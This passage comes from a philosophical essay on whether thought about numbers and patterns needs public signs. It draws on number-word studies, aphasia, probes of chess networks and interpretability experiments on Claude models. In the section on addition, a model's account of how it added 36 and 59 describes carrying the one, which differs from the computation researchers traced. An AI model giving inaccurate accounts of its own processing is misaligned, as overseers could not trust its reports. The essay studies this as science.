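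Tsimane' children provide further evidence that understanding exact equality is separate from knowing how to count. According to MIT's page on a study by Jara-Ettinger and others, the children tended to understand exact equality at around the time they learned to count. But some understood it before they had mastered counting, and some who had mastered counting still didn't understand it.

Words may still play a part in how children come to think about particular large numbers. Children typically learn what "one" means, then "two", "three" and sometimes "four", in separate steps. They then understand all the other number words they know more or less at once, so researchers don't find children who understand "five" but not "six". A plausible explanation is that the child notices that the next word in the list always goes with one more thing, and can then apply this to words whose meanings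 they have never learned individually. On this account, the child learns how the numbers are related from the order of the list, and doesn't just use the words to label numbers they already have in mind.

The newest study of this kind, *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language* (da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues, 2026), found that the language of the Awetý of Brazil has exactly twenty number terms, not the five or ten that other researchers had reported. The terms are based on hands and feet, as Hobbes would probably have expected. The expression for ten means that our hands are complete, and the one for twenty that our feet are. Twelve Awetý speakers matched sets of up to 20 visible blocks with an average accuracy of 95 to 97 per cent. They were 87.5 per cent accurate when putting out a block for each of a series of recorded knocks, in random order. Twelve speakers of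 Brazilian Portuguese did slightly better, but no difference between the groups was statistically reliable.

These results fit Pitt's findings but don't test them, since da Silva Sinha and colleagues never used numbers above 20. If Awetý speakers could match 25 knocks as accurately as 19, the end of the list would not be the limit Pitt and colleagues think it is.

### Calculating after losing language

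All these people either had number words or had never learned them, but someone can also learn them and then lose language. MIT's page mentions a mild, temporary version of this loss, in which English speakers behaved somewhat like the Pirahã in exact matching tasks while researchers kept their verbal abilities busy with something else. So even people who have known how to count since childhood seem to use words when they take in how many things there are.

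*Aphasia* is the loss of language through brain damage, often from a stroke. In "Agrammatic but numerate" (2005), Rosemary Varley and her colleagues described three men with severe aphasia who had great difficulty with grammar. They couldn't reliably understand a sentence like "The lion chased the man", in which only word order shows who chased whom. Yet they could add, subtract, multiply and divide with written numerals.

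They could also handle problems in which order or grouping matters. In arithmetic, as in a sentence, the same elements can mean different things when arranged differently:

5 × (6 + 2) = 40, but (5 × 6) + 2 = 32.

Someone who only remembered sums by rote, or saw a problem as a string of familiar symbols, would have no reason to treat these two differently. So an adult can't be using the grammar of a language like English to work out the structure of a calculation.

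Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson make a broader case in "Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought" (2024). They argue that people with severe aphasia can still reason in many ways, and that the brain's language areas respond little when healthy people do arithmetic or solve logical problems. Other people have good language but serious difficulty reasoning. So language appears to be neither necessary nor sufficient for these kinds of thinking. They add that languages have features that make communication efficient. For example, common words tend to be short, and words that depend on each other tend to be close together in a sentence.

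Gibson and Piantadosi also co-wrote the Tsimane' study, which concluded that language makes large exact number concepts possible. The two positions are compatible if language is mainly a way of passing on what people know, including how to count. An adult might need other people's words to learn the concept of seven, and later calculate with it using parts of the brain that don't process language.

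The aphasia evidence therefore bears on whether people need language to *use* a concept, but leaves open whether they need it to *acquire* one. Varley's patients learned arithmetic long before their illness, presumably from teachers who talked to them, so their abilities do not show whether they could have learned it without language. The claim that language is mainly for communication does not count against Pettit either, because his imagined creatures speak to communicate and gain new mental abilities as a result.

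### Whether written numerals are public signs

Even the conclusion about use depends on how we classify numerals. The numeral "7" isn't an English word. A French reader calls it *sept*, and a person with aphasia may understand it without being able to produce any word for it. But it is a public sign in the same sense as a word, because people share it and use it to tell one another things, as on a price tag or a front door. The numerals that helped the chimpanzee Sheba choose the smaller heap of sweets were public signs in this sense too.

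Varley's patients had lost much of their language, but they still had these signs and calculated with them. Their case shows that exact arithmetic can survive the loss of grammar, but not that it can survive without any signs. Varley's findings are therefore consistent with the view that thinking about seven always requires a sign for seven.

To refute that person, researchers would need someone who could no longer use words, numerals or fingers to stand for numbers, but could still tell that a clock had struck eleven and not twelve. Such a person would be very hard to test, because most ways of asking the question or answering it involve a sign for the number. The bowls of pebbles might get round this, since the person could listen to the clock and then point to the bowl with as many pebbles as there had been strokes. But if they chose correctly, a defender of signs could reply that they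 were using the pebbles as signs.

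## A chess program and the grandmasters who learned from it

People without number words still have a language, but AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, has no words at all. It started from the rules alone and learned by playing against itself, without studying human games, and it became stronger than top human players and earlier chess programs. If AlphaZero could think about the patterns it responds to, that would be good evidence that such thought doesn't require public signs. Researchers can also record all of its internal activity, which they can't do with a pigeon.

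### How self-play changes a network

A neural network is a long calculation. The chess position goes in as a list of numbers, and each layer of the network turns one list into another, mostly by multiplying and adding. The multipliers are the network's *weights*. AlphaZero's network outputs a probability for each possible move and a forecast of the game's result. The numbers the layers produce along the way are its *internal activity*, which changes with the position. One late layer produces 16,384 of these numbers.

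The weights start out random, so the program plays its first games badly. But during play, a search procedure follows the more promising moves some way ahead and usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. Training then adjusts the weights slightly to bring the guess closer to what the search found and the forecast closer to how the game ended. For example, if the network gave a knight move 10 per cent and the search gave it 60, the network will afterwards give that move a little more than 10, both in that position and in others that produce similar activity.

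In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) studied a network that had gone through a million of these adjustments, each based on 4,096 positions. The procedure contains no reference to a safe king or a strong pair of bishops.

### Reading a property from the activity

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's internal activity. Take the property of still having both bishops. The researchers run many positions through the network, record one layer's activity for each, and label each position according to whether the player to move has both bishops. They then look for the weights *w* and the constant *b* that best reproduce the labels:

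score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + *w*₃*z*₃ + … + *b*

where the *z*s are the activity. A positive score means "both bishops" and a negative score means "not both". Suppose a layer had only three numbers, and training gave the probe the weights 1, −1 and 2 and the constant −2:

- Activity (2, 0, 1) scores 2 − 0 + 2 − 2 = 2, so the probe answers "both".
- Activity (1, 2, 0) scores 1 − 2 + 0 − 2 = −3, so the probe answers "not both".

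This training changes only the probe's weights, not the network's. The formula is the same kind of weighted sum that Vokey and Tangen's simulated pigeons used to sort paintings.

McGrath and colleagues took positions from 100,000 human games. They labelled the positions using 116 properties of their own and formulas from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose programmers had spelled out ideas such as king safety. They trained a separate probe for each property, at every layer and at many stages of AlphaZero's training. Many probes did badly until about 32,000 training steps. After that, accuracy rose through the first ten or so layers and levelled off in the later layers. Probes also did badly on the raw input and on an untrained network, so AlphaZero's training must have made these properties easier to read.

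*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) calls AlphaZero an ideal independent test, because a network trained on human data might have picked up human ideas from it. But people still supplied the names for the concepts. A probe for king safety finds whatever in the network's activity correlates with Stockfish's formula, and AlphaZero may not divide chess into the same concepts. As AlphaZero's play got stronger, its activity matched Stockfish's score for threats less closely.

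Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of McGrath's co-authors, compared games between versions of AlphaZero before he saw the other results. He judged that the version at 16,000 training steps had only a crude grasp of what pieces were worth, while the one at 32,000 had a solid one. His judgement matches the timing of the probe results, but that doesn't show that the activity the probes measured improved the play.

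### Whether the network uses what a probe finds

A botanist can read dry summers from a tree's rings, though the tree itself doesn't use that record. A successful probe might likewise find information that the rest of the network doesn't use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, describes this information as possibly "leftover" from earlier processing. The experiments in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed that probes could detect a property in a network well above chance even when the property varied at random and didn't help with the network's task.

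AlphaZero may provide an example. McGrath and colleagues could read Stockfish's "imbalance" score, which concerns the mix of pieces on each side, from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last shared layer. The score also contributed almost nothing when they tried to predict AlphaZero's forecasts from a few such scores. They say explicitly that their methods show correlation, not causation.

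To find out whether a network uses a pattern, researchers have to *intervene*, which means changing the activity and seeing what happens to the output. In the small example above, adding the probe's own weights (1, −1, 2) to the second position's activity turns (1, 2, 0) into (2, 1, 2). The probe's score rises from −3 to 3, so it now indicates both bishops, though nothing on the board has changed. Since that rise is just arithmetic, the informative test is whether the network now chooses a different move.

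In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) did this with Leela Chess Zero, a public program modelled on AlphaZero. In positions where Leela found a single best line, a probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy. They also replaced the activity for one square at a time with activity from a slightly altered position. Leela's choice depended unusually heavily on the activity for squares where later moves would land, so it was using information about future moves.

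But a network can use information and still act against it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would have chosen if its calculation had stopped at each layer. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. The later moves of the winning line could still be read from the network's activity, and interfering with this information still made the winning move less likely. In one puzzle, cutting a single link between two squares reduced the winning move's probability from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent. The late layers favoured safe play, and most of the winning moves involved a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the network's activity away from safe play, Leela solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles in which it had previously abandoned the winning move.

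Earlier work had found that the choice of replacement activity in an intervention can change the conclusion, so *The Weight of Silence* (2026), another chess study, ran six types of intervention instead of one. Adding a vector may also produce activity that no real position would, and then we might learn little from the network's response about how it normally plays.

### Patterns without human names

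McGrath's probes could find only properties that people had already described. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ones that people had not. They represented a concept as a *concept vector*, a list of weights like a probe's, which picks out a direction in the activity. Since they had no labels, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines that it had considered and rated lower. They looked for a vector *v* that scored the preferred line higher at every step *t*:

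*v* · *z*ₜ(preferred) > *v* · *z*ₜ(rejected)

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results, as a probe does. Many vectors would meet these conditions, so the method favours one with few, small weights. The starting positions were ones where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves, which made the patterns more likely to be advanced.

Schut and colleagues then filtered the candidates, first by checking whether another network could learn each concept from examples. They used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the example positions. They trained it to copy the final version's moves in some of the examples and tested it on others. It improved much more than it did after the same training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

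The second filter, for novelty, kept a vector only if the main patterns of activity from AlphaZero's own games reconstructed it better than those from grandmasters' games. This removed another 27.1 per cent and left about 17 of every 1,000 candidates. "Novel" here means uncommon in human games, as represented inside AlphaZero, so some players may already have had the idea.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study, also reports that amplifying a concept vector in AlphaZero's activity changed its moves. At least some of these vectors therefore influence its play.

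### Four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each worked on three or four concepts, a different set for each player, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first solved puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as right if it matched AlphaZero's move. No one told them at any stage which concept a puzzle belonged to.

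| Grandmaster | Right before seeing AlphaZero's play | Right afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

Together the grandmasters went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because 13 results that include two falls and three ties must be more spread out than it implies. I calculate a standard error of at least 0.3, which would still leave the gain more than twice its standard error.

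The larger problem is that the study reports no control group. Schut and colleagues could compare the student network's progress with its progress on random positions, but no grandmaster studied AlphaZero's play in random positions. By the last stage, the players had learned that the right answer was often a strange-looking move, so they might have done better simply by looking for such moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players of this standard do so anyway. They call the result a proof of concept.

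### Whether AlphaZero does more than respond

A functionalist would say that AlphaZero, like Pettit's pecking robot, has beliefs about the current position. It is harder to say whether AlphaZero has any beliefs about the patterns.

The vectors don't show that it does. An intervention establishes that a pattern in the activity affects the move, but sensitisation already implies something similar. Altering whatever registers triangles in the pigeon's brain would presumably alter its pecking too. In Pettit's terms, the intervention shows that there is a representation *in* AlphaZero that affects its moves, but not that there is one *for* AlphaZero.

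The concept vector gives the researchers what the pigeon seemed to lack, a single thing that stands for the pattern apart from any instance. They can write it down and apply it to any position. The network does not have the vector in that form, because there it is only ever one component of the activity for some particular position.

Leela's look-ahead is better evidence of something more than responding to a pattern, because the network represents a move that isn't on the board yet. This is a step towards using a pattern when no instance of it is present. But the network is still working out what could happen in the current position, and that position prompts all of it. Pettit's hunters can think of a kind of animal when no animal is there, whereas AlphaZero has no way to show that it has a kind of position in mind. It can only output moves and a forecast, and it can't answer questions,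 unlike the language models in which researchers have found similar vectors.

Some researchers doubt that chess networks have even the weaker sort of concept. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues applied a version of Schut's method to a different network, which had not learned by self-play. They tested it on Chess960, a form of chess in which the back-row pieces start in a random order. Accuracy for knight outposts (well-protected advanced squares for a knight) fell from 83.6 to 72.4 per cent. Human concepts also became harder to read in the deeper layers. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns rather than abstract understanding.

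This goes further than the evidence allows. With concept vectors, accuracy fell by about 4 to 11 points across the six concepts but remained above 70 per cent. A vector fitted to ordinary positions may also miss a concept that the network represents a little differently in unusual ones. By the deeper layers, the network may have already used the information. The results do suggest that these patterns are less general than their names imply, as was also true of what the pigeons responded to when they seemed to be sorting photographs by whether they showed people.

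### What the examples did for the players

The grandmasters could certainly think about patterns, since they have words and a lifetime of chess, but that doesn't show whether they came to think about *these* patterns. Their better scores on new puzzles don't show it either, because the student network also improved on new puzzles after learning from the same kind of examples. If the network's improvement was only sensitisation, the grandmasters' could have been too.

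Their comments don't settle the question. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved it somewhere else, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's advance exposed the black king, so White could later sacrifice the queen. In a second puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepared an unusual pawn sacrifice. The player called the later pawn advance "not natural" and explained well what the queen move achieved, but those comments concerned only one position. Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be clear what the two puzzles have in common. They suggest that both involve exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for strategic ends, but that would describe a lot of strong chess. The player who commented on the second puzzle improved from zero correct out of four on this concept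 to two.

A player might still have wondered what the solutions had in common. Even without finding the answer, that player would have been thinking about the shared pattern, under the description "whatever these have in common". If the players were looking for strange moves in general, they also had a kind of move in mind, though not the kind that the vector picks out.

The puzzles served as signs, though they were not names. People chose them and showed them to the players to convey something, like the tailor's swatch in Pettit's discussion of examples. But a chess position has many features, and nobody told the players which ones to ignore. So examples may be enough to teach people a way of responding without making clear what they are responding to. Schut and colleagues think that a truly new concept may need a new word, and they used puzzles to avoid inventing one.

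A larger study could test whether having a word for a concept helps players learn it. One group of strong players would see the examples for each concept under a made-up name, a second would see the same examples without names, and a third would study random positions from AlphaZero's games. Everyone would then solve new puzzles and group unfamiliar positions that belonged together. If the first two groups solved equally many puzzles but only the first could sort the positions, the examples would have been enough to guide the players' moves, and the names would have helped them tell one pattern from another.

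## A language model asked about a concept put into its processing

AlphaZero outputs only moves and a forecast, so nobody can ask it about the patterns it uses. A *language model* can produce an answer. It is a neural network that developers train to continue text, and usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. It handles text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and its last layer scores every token that might come next. Its answer to a question about its own processing may therefore be only a likely continuation of the question.

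### A sum done one way and explained another

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's Claude models added 36 and 59. The model used two parallel routes, one to estimate the size of the answer and one to work out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, its answer described carrying the one.

Carrying the one is the method that children learn at school:

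- 6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1.
- 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, so the answer is 95.

The two routes work more like this, although the exact range is only an illustration:

- 36 plus nearly 60 is somewhere from 88 to 97.
- 6 + 9 ends in 5.
- The only number from 88 to 97 that ends in 5 is 95.

Ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one with each last digit, so a fairly rough estimate is good enough. This method needs no carrying, because the estimate already covers the tens.

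In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues remark that what a model reports about its addition has little to do with how it got the result. They compare this with *choice blindness* in people. In choice blindness experiments, someone who picks one of two photographs and is secretly handed the other will often explain why they chose the one they were handed.

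A plausible explanation is that the model learned to describe addition from texts that explain the school method, but learned to add in whatever way gave the right next token. Nothing in its training connected the two. The pattern "ends in 5" helped to produce the answer, so the model contained a representation of it, but the model's own explanation gives no sign that this was a representation for the model. Still, one wrong explanation doesn't show that a model can never consult any of its patterns. To test whether a model can, researchers need to know what is in its activity before they ask about it.

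### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

One way to find out is to put a concept into the model's processing. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic identified millions of *features* in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. A feature is a direction in the model's activity, like the concept vectors in AlphaZero. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes one that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input was a picture or a description in English or another language. It responded weakly to similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks, but reached its strongest levels only for the Golden Gate Bridge.

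The researchers then held the feature at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model normally answered that it had none. With the feature strengthened, it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", and it brought conversations on any subject back to the bridge.

The bridge is a single thing, but Templeton and colleagues also found features for properties. One responded to transit infrastructure, including trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes.

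Strengthening a feature tells us more than reading one. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, trained probes to detect ambition, envy, democracy and investigation in the activity of several open models (models that anyone can download and examine). The ambition probe's reading rose and fell with the text of a story. Like the chess probes, this probe can detect a pattern without showing whether the model uses it.

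Neither result shows that a model can consult the pattern. The pattern could affect what the model writes without the model noticing, just as a person may hum a tune all morning without noticing. The model might later remark that it kept mentioning the bridge, but it could have learned that by reading its own earlier words. A good test therefore requires asking the model about the pattern before the pattern has influenced what it writes.

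### Adding a concept and asking about it

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, devised such a test, called *concept injection*. With the word "bread", it goes like this:

1. Give the model the request "Tell me about bread" and record its activity just before it answers.
2. Subtract its average activity for the same request with other words. The result is a vector *v* for what is peculiar to bread.
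3. In a new conversation, tell the model that researchers may inject thoughts into its activity, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
4. Meanwhile, change the activity *h* in one layer to *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength of the injection.

An answer counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then identified the concept correctly. Another Claude model graded the answers.

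Lindsey tested nine released Claude models with 50 randomly chosen words. The best, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials when the injection was of moderate strength and in the most effective layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. When Lindsey injected nothing, the released models made no false claims in 100 trials. That result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent, which is too low to explain the 20 per cent success rate.

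Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Models with only the initial training on text often claimed to detect thoughts that weren't there, and none had a success rate higher than its false alarm rate. Some versions with different later training also had many false alarms.

When the model succeeded, it did so early in its answer. In one example, Lindsey made a vector from the difference between text in capital letters and ordinary text. With this vector added to its activity, Opus 4.1 immediately reported an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred this. It also called the thought "overly intense", but Lindsey warns that such details may be made up.

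### Whether the vector only makes its own word more likely

A simpler explanation may be that adding the vector for bread just makes the model more likely to write "bread". If someone asks what it is thinking about, it will naturally begin "I am thinking about", and the vector may then supply the last word. The answer would be correct even though the model had noticed nothing. Lindsey makes the same point, and therefore gives more weight to whether the model detects an injected thought, since being more likely to write "bread" is not enough to make it answer yes.

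The vector might also make the model more likely to answer yes to any question. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same vectors while asking the model unrelated questions that it normally answered no to. The model didn't answer yes any more often.

A subtler possibility is that a model with a tendency to write about bread claims to have detected a thought because the claim lets it mention bread. Lindsey therefore changed the request, asking the model to talk about a concept of its own choice if it detected nothing. Either answer would then let it mention bread, but Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18 per cent of 50 trials.

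So something in the model seems to respond to the injection itself. Lindsey suggests a mechanism that detects activity that doesn't fit the context. Since nobody injects concepts during training, the mechanism must have developed for some other purpose. It may not identify the concept. Random vectors also led Opus 4.1 to report injected thoughts, though the vectors had to be much stronger and it did so in only 9 of 100 trials. The words it gave in those trials followed no obvious pattern.

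The successes could therefore come from two fairly simple processes. The first detects unusual activity and produces the yes without identifying the concept, just as a smoke alarm goes off whatever is burning. The vector's ordinary effect on the output then produces the word.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment extensively with large open models, and their results support this explanation. The models could detect that something was unusual even when they couldn't reliably identify the injected concept. Their wrong answers tended to be common words for concrete things. Lindsey had similarly found that when one version of Opus 4 reported thoughts that nobody had injected, its most frequent answers were "apple" and "elephant".

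In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found moderate detection rates and no false alarms across varied prompts. Models did best when answering in the assistant role they learn in later training. Lindsey co-wrote the paper, so Lederman and Mahowald's study is the more independent check.

The wording of the question also affects the answers. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, injection raised the share of yes answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but just 2 of the 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised something about its own state.

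### Whether the model meant to say "bread"

Lindsey also tested whether a model's answers can depend on an earlier state. The model read a sentence and had to give the first word that came to mind, but Lindsey replaced its answer with "bread", which was unrelated to the sentence. When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually said it was an accident. It was more likely to accept the word as intended if Lindsey had added the vector for bread to its activity before the false answer. It sometimes made up a reason why bread had come to mind, as people do in experiments on choice blindness.

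Adding the vector *after* the false answer did not have this effect. The model's answer must therefore have depended partly on its earlier activity, not just on the text. This is fairly good evidence that models can use information about their own past states. But the most effective layer was only slightly past the middle of the model, earlier than in the main experiment. Lindsey concludes that different circuits probably support different narrow abilities, and finds no evidence of a general ability to inspect internal states.

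### Finding what a model is ready to say

All these experiments put an artificial pattern into the model. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked instead for patterns that a model forms on its own and could put into words, whether or not it does. They worked mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The idea is to make a tiny change to the activity in a middle layer and see how it affects the scores of possible words, both at that point in the text and later. The effect depends on what the text is about. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged it over 1,000 texts, to separate a general readiness to say a word from the needs of one context. For a layer ℓ, they calculated

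*J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*(last) / ∂*h*(ℓ)

where *h*(ℓ) is the activity in that layer and *h*(last) is the activity in the last layer. The fraction is a table of how much each number in the last layer changes for a small change in each number in layer ℓ. The model already has a table, *W*, for turning its last layer into word scores. Multiplying the two tables gives one vector for each word in the model's vocabulary. The match between a word's vector and the activity at a given moment indicates how ready the model is to say that word.

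Gurnee and colleagues use the term *J-space* for the part of the activity that a small number of these vectors can make up. Typically about 25 of the vectors were active at once, and together they never accounted for more than a tenth of the variation in the activity. When the model read a long list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far were present in the J-space at any point.

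A concept could be present in the model's processing without appearing in its output. The researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting. As it copied the word "crookedly", the top word in the J-space over a range of layers was "orange". When they told it to work out 3² − 2 during the same task, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones.

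Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space a *workspace*, after the global workspace theory in neuroscience. According to that theory, most processing in the brain is automatic, and information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. The researchers take no position on whether a model feels anything. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, call the finding a landmark but list important differences from the brain, including the near-absence of self-sustaining activity.

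### Reasoning that depended on the workspace

When the model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it answers 8. The word "spider" is in neither the sentence nor the answer, but it appears in the J-space. When the researchers replaced the spider vector with the ant vector and left the rest of the activity unchanged, the model answered 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden middle step like this one, the replacement produced the answer that fitted the new step in 70 per cent of trials with Sonnet 4.5.

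Exchanging the spider vector for the ant vector worked in earlier layers than exchanging "eight" for "six" directly, so the model seems to use "spider" before it has reached the answer. If the exchange worked only because the spider vector already contained a little of "eight" and the ant vector a little of "six", it should have worked in the same layers as exchanging the answers.

One exchange could also change the answers to several questions. When France was replaced by China, the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Gurnee and colleagues tried 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The exchange put the expected answer first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. A representation that works with many different questions is the sort of reusable part that Evans thought concepts should provide. But even at double strength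 the exchange failed in nearly half the trials, and it did especially badly with numbers. The model may do some simple arithmetic outside the J-space, or the word vectors may not match how it represents small numbers.

The researchers also removed the ten strongest vectors at each point in the text, except those for words the model was about to output. In the most drastic version, the model's success at questions with a hidden middle step fell almost to zero, but it could still judge whether a text was positive or negative and answer multiple-choice questions about facts. Its performance on mathematical problems fell much less if it wrote out its working. Gurnee and colleagues think the written working then held information that the J-space would otherwise have had to hold. If so, the written steps would serve as private marks, although they consist of public words and figures.

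Intermediate results in arithmetic can be available in this way too. While Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-space contained 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers. This is consistent with the case of 36 + 59, because a model might be able to report the result of each step without having access to how it obtained it.

### Properties that guide the output from outside

A model that continues a text with lines of a regular width has to track how many characters each line contains. When Gurnee and colleagues had a model continue such a text, no numbers appeared in the J-space, yet the model broke the lines in about the right place. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not change where it broke them.

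They then asked how long a line in the same text was. This time numbers appeared in the J-space, and the model answered 46. When they exchanged the numbers, it answered 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, it answered F, as in "forty-six", and exchanging the numbers changed the answer to S. The results were similar across 11 passages.

Information can be in the J-space even when the task doesn't require it to be there. When the model read a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" was in the J-space whatever the task. Replacing it with "French" changed the model's answer about the language of the passage, and changed its example of a famous author in that language from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the model had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

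The line-length experiment comes closer than the pigeon experiments to separating a response to a property from the ability to use information about that property in other ways, because the system and the text stay the same and the only difference is whether someone asks about the line's length. When the model is just continuing the text, the length of a line guides its output much as the shape of a door guides Pettit's pigeon. When someone asks about the length, the model can use the same information to answer and to take a further step of reasoning.

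The method finds only concepts that have a single token, and some of the word lists it produces make no sense to the researchers. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model connects them, or whether it represents the spider as the thing that has the legs.

The method could also miss reasoning carried by other patterns, since it looks only for patterns connected with words. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues found vectors for the middle step in 90 questions without using the word vectors, and divided each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Exchanging the inside part changed the answer as expected in 61 per cent of trials. Exchanging the outside part, which was much larger, did so in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers prevented it from affecting the J-space. Patterns close to words therefore seem to carry most of this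 reasoning.

Anthropic's researchers were studying their own company's models, so outside tests are valuable. Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, has independently replicated some of the findings on an open model. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also describes a reproduction of a small example.

### Beckmann and Queloz's case for concepts

Beckmann and Queloz wrote before the workspace study, and they base their argument on features like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. They take understanding something to mean grasping how its parts or aspects are connected. A feature connects many different descriptions and pictures of the same thing, so they credit models that form such features with "conceptual understanding". They regard this as the most basic of three kinds of understanding, the other two being understanding of facts about the world and of the principles behind those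 facts.

Their argument requires the feature to match the bridge, be specific to it, affect the model's behaviour and help to explain the model's successes. It must also be possible to apply the feature wrongly. Some philosophers think this only requires other people to be able to judge its use as right or wrong. Others think the feature must have the *function* of representing the bridge, so that its activation by something else is an error. Beckmann and Queloz cite Mollo and Millière's argument that training can provide such functions, because it keeps and strengthens internal states that have useful effects.

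But Pettit's pigeon could meet all these conditions too. Its training has strengthened a brain state that responds to triangular doors and leads to successful pecking. If a diamond-shaped door set off that state, we could call this an error. Beckmann and Queloz therefore make a good case that language models have concepts in the weak sense, which many critics deny, but meeting their criteria doesn't show that a model can think about the property itself.

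### Statistics or content

Sceptics can question even the weak sense by saying that features encode only the statistics of text. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu, 2026) draws a distinction that is useful for this objection, though it doesn't argue directly that language models lack concepts. A *statistical encoding* compresses regularities in data. A *content-manipulable representation* stands for something, and the system uses it in ways that depend on what it stands for. It can also be wrong in a way that the system's own organisation registers. Wu argues that making a statistical encoding more complex doesn't turn it into a content-manipulable representation.

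A sceptic would say that exchanging spider for ant merely moves the model from the statistics of text about spiders to those of text about ants, where "six" tends to go with "legs". Exchanging France for China could work the same way, since texts also connect each country with its capital, language and continent. The objection is hard to answer with more examples, because any true connection used by a system that learned from text is likely to be a regularity in text too. But if no behaviour could count against the objection, we learn little from it about these models in particular.

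Wu's condition about error is easier to test. The models that disowned the word "bread" detected a mismatch between that word and what they had been about to say, but they didn't discover that they had misclassified anything. A closer test would be to strengthen the bridge feature while showing a model a picture of a lighthouse. If the model answered that the picture seemed to show a bridge but that this must be a mistake, it would be questioning its own classification, as Sellars's John learned to do with the tie.

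### The property or the internal state

In concept injection experiments, researchers ask a model about its own activity. If the model correctly reports an injected thought about justice, its report is about the thought. A person can notice a tune in their head without considering anything about music, and can consider what waltzes have in common without noticing anything about their own mind. So a model could do perfectly in Lindsey's experiment and have no beliefs about justice, or do badly and have many. If Lederman and Mahowald are right, the model may detect only that its activity is unusual. If a model can report an internal state in this way, that state is at most something the model thinks about.

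A model's use of a concept in reasoning is better evidence that it is thinking about the property. Gurnee and colleagues say it is unclear whether the J-space contains representations *of* the model's states or only representations that are easier for the rest of the model to use. The second kind would be enough for thinking about a property, just as a person can think about a tree without inspecting the mental state that represents it.

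However, using a concept in reasoning does not always amount to thinking about the concept itself. When the model answers that a line has 46 characters, it attributes a property to that line, much as the pigeon takes a door to be triangular. The model can do more with this information than the pigeon can, but its answer is still about one instance.

In the spider example, the sentence about web-spinning concerns a kind of animal, no spider is in view, and the model uses a representation of that kind to work out something else about it. Pettit's hunters similarly have a sort of animal in mind before any has appeared. On a functionalist account, this is a reason to say that the model is thinking about the kind, and a stronger reason than any that AlphaZero's activity provides.

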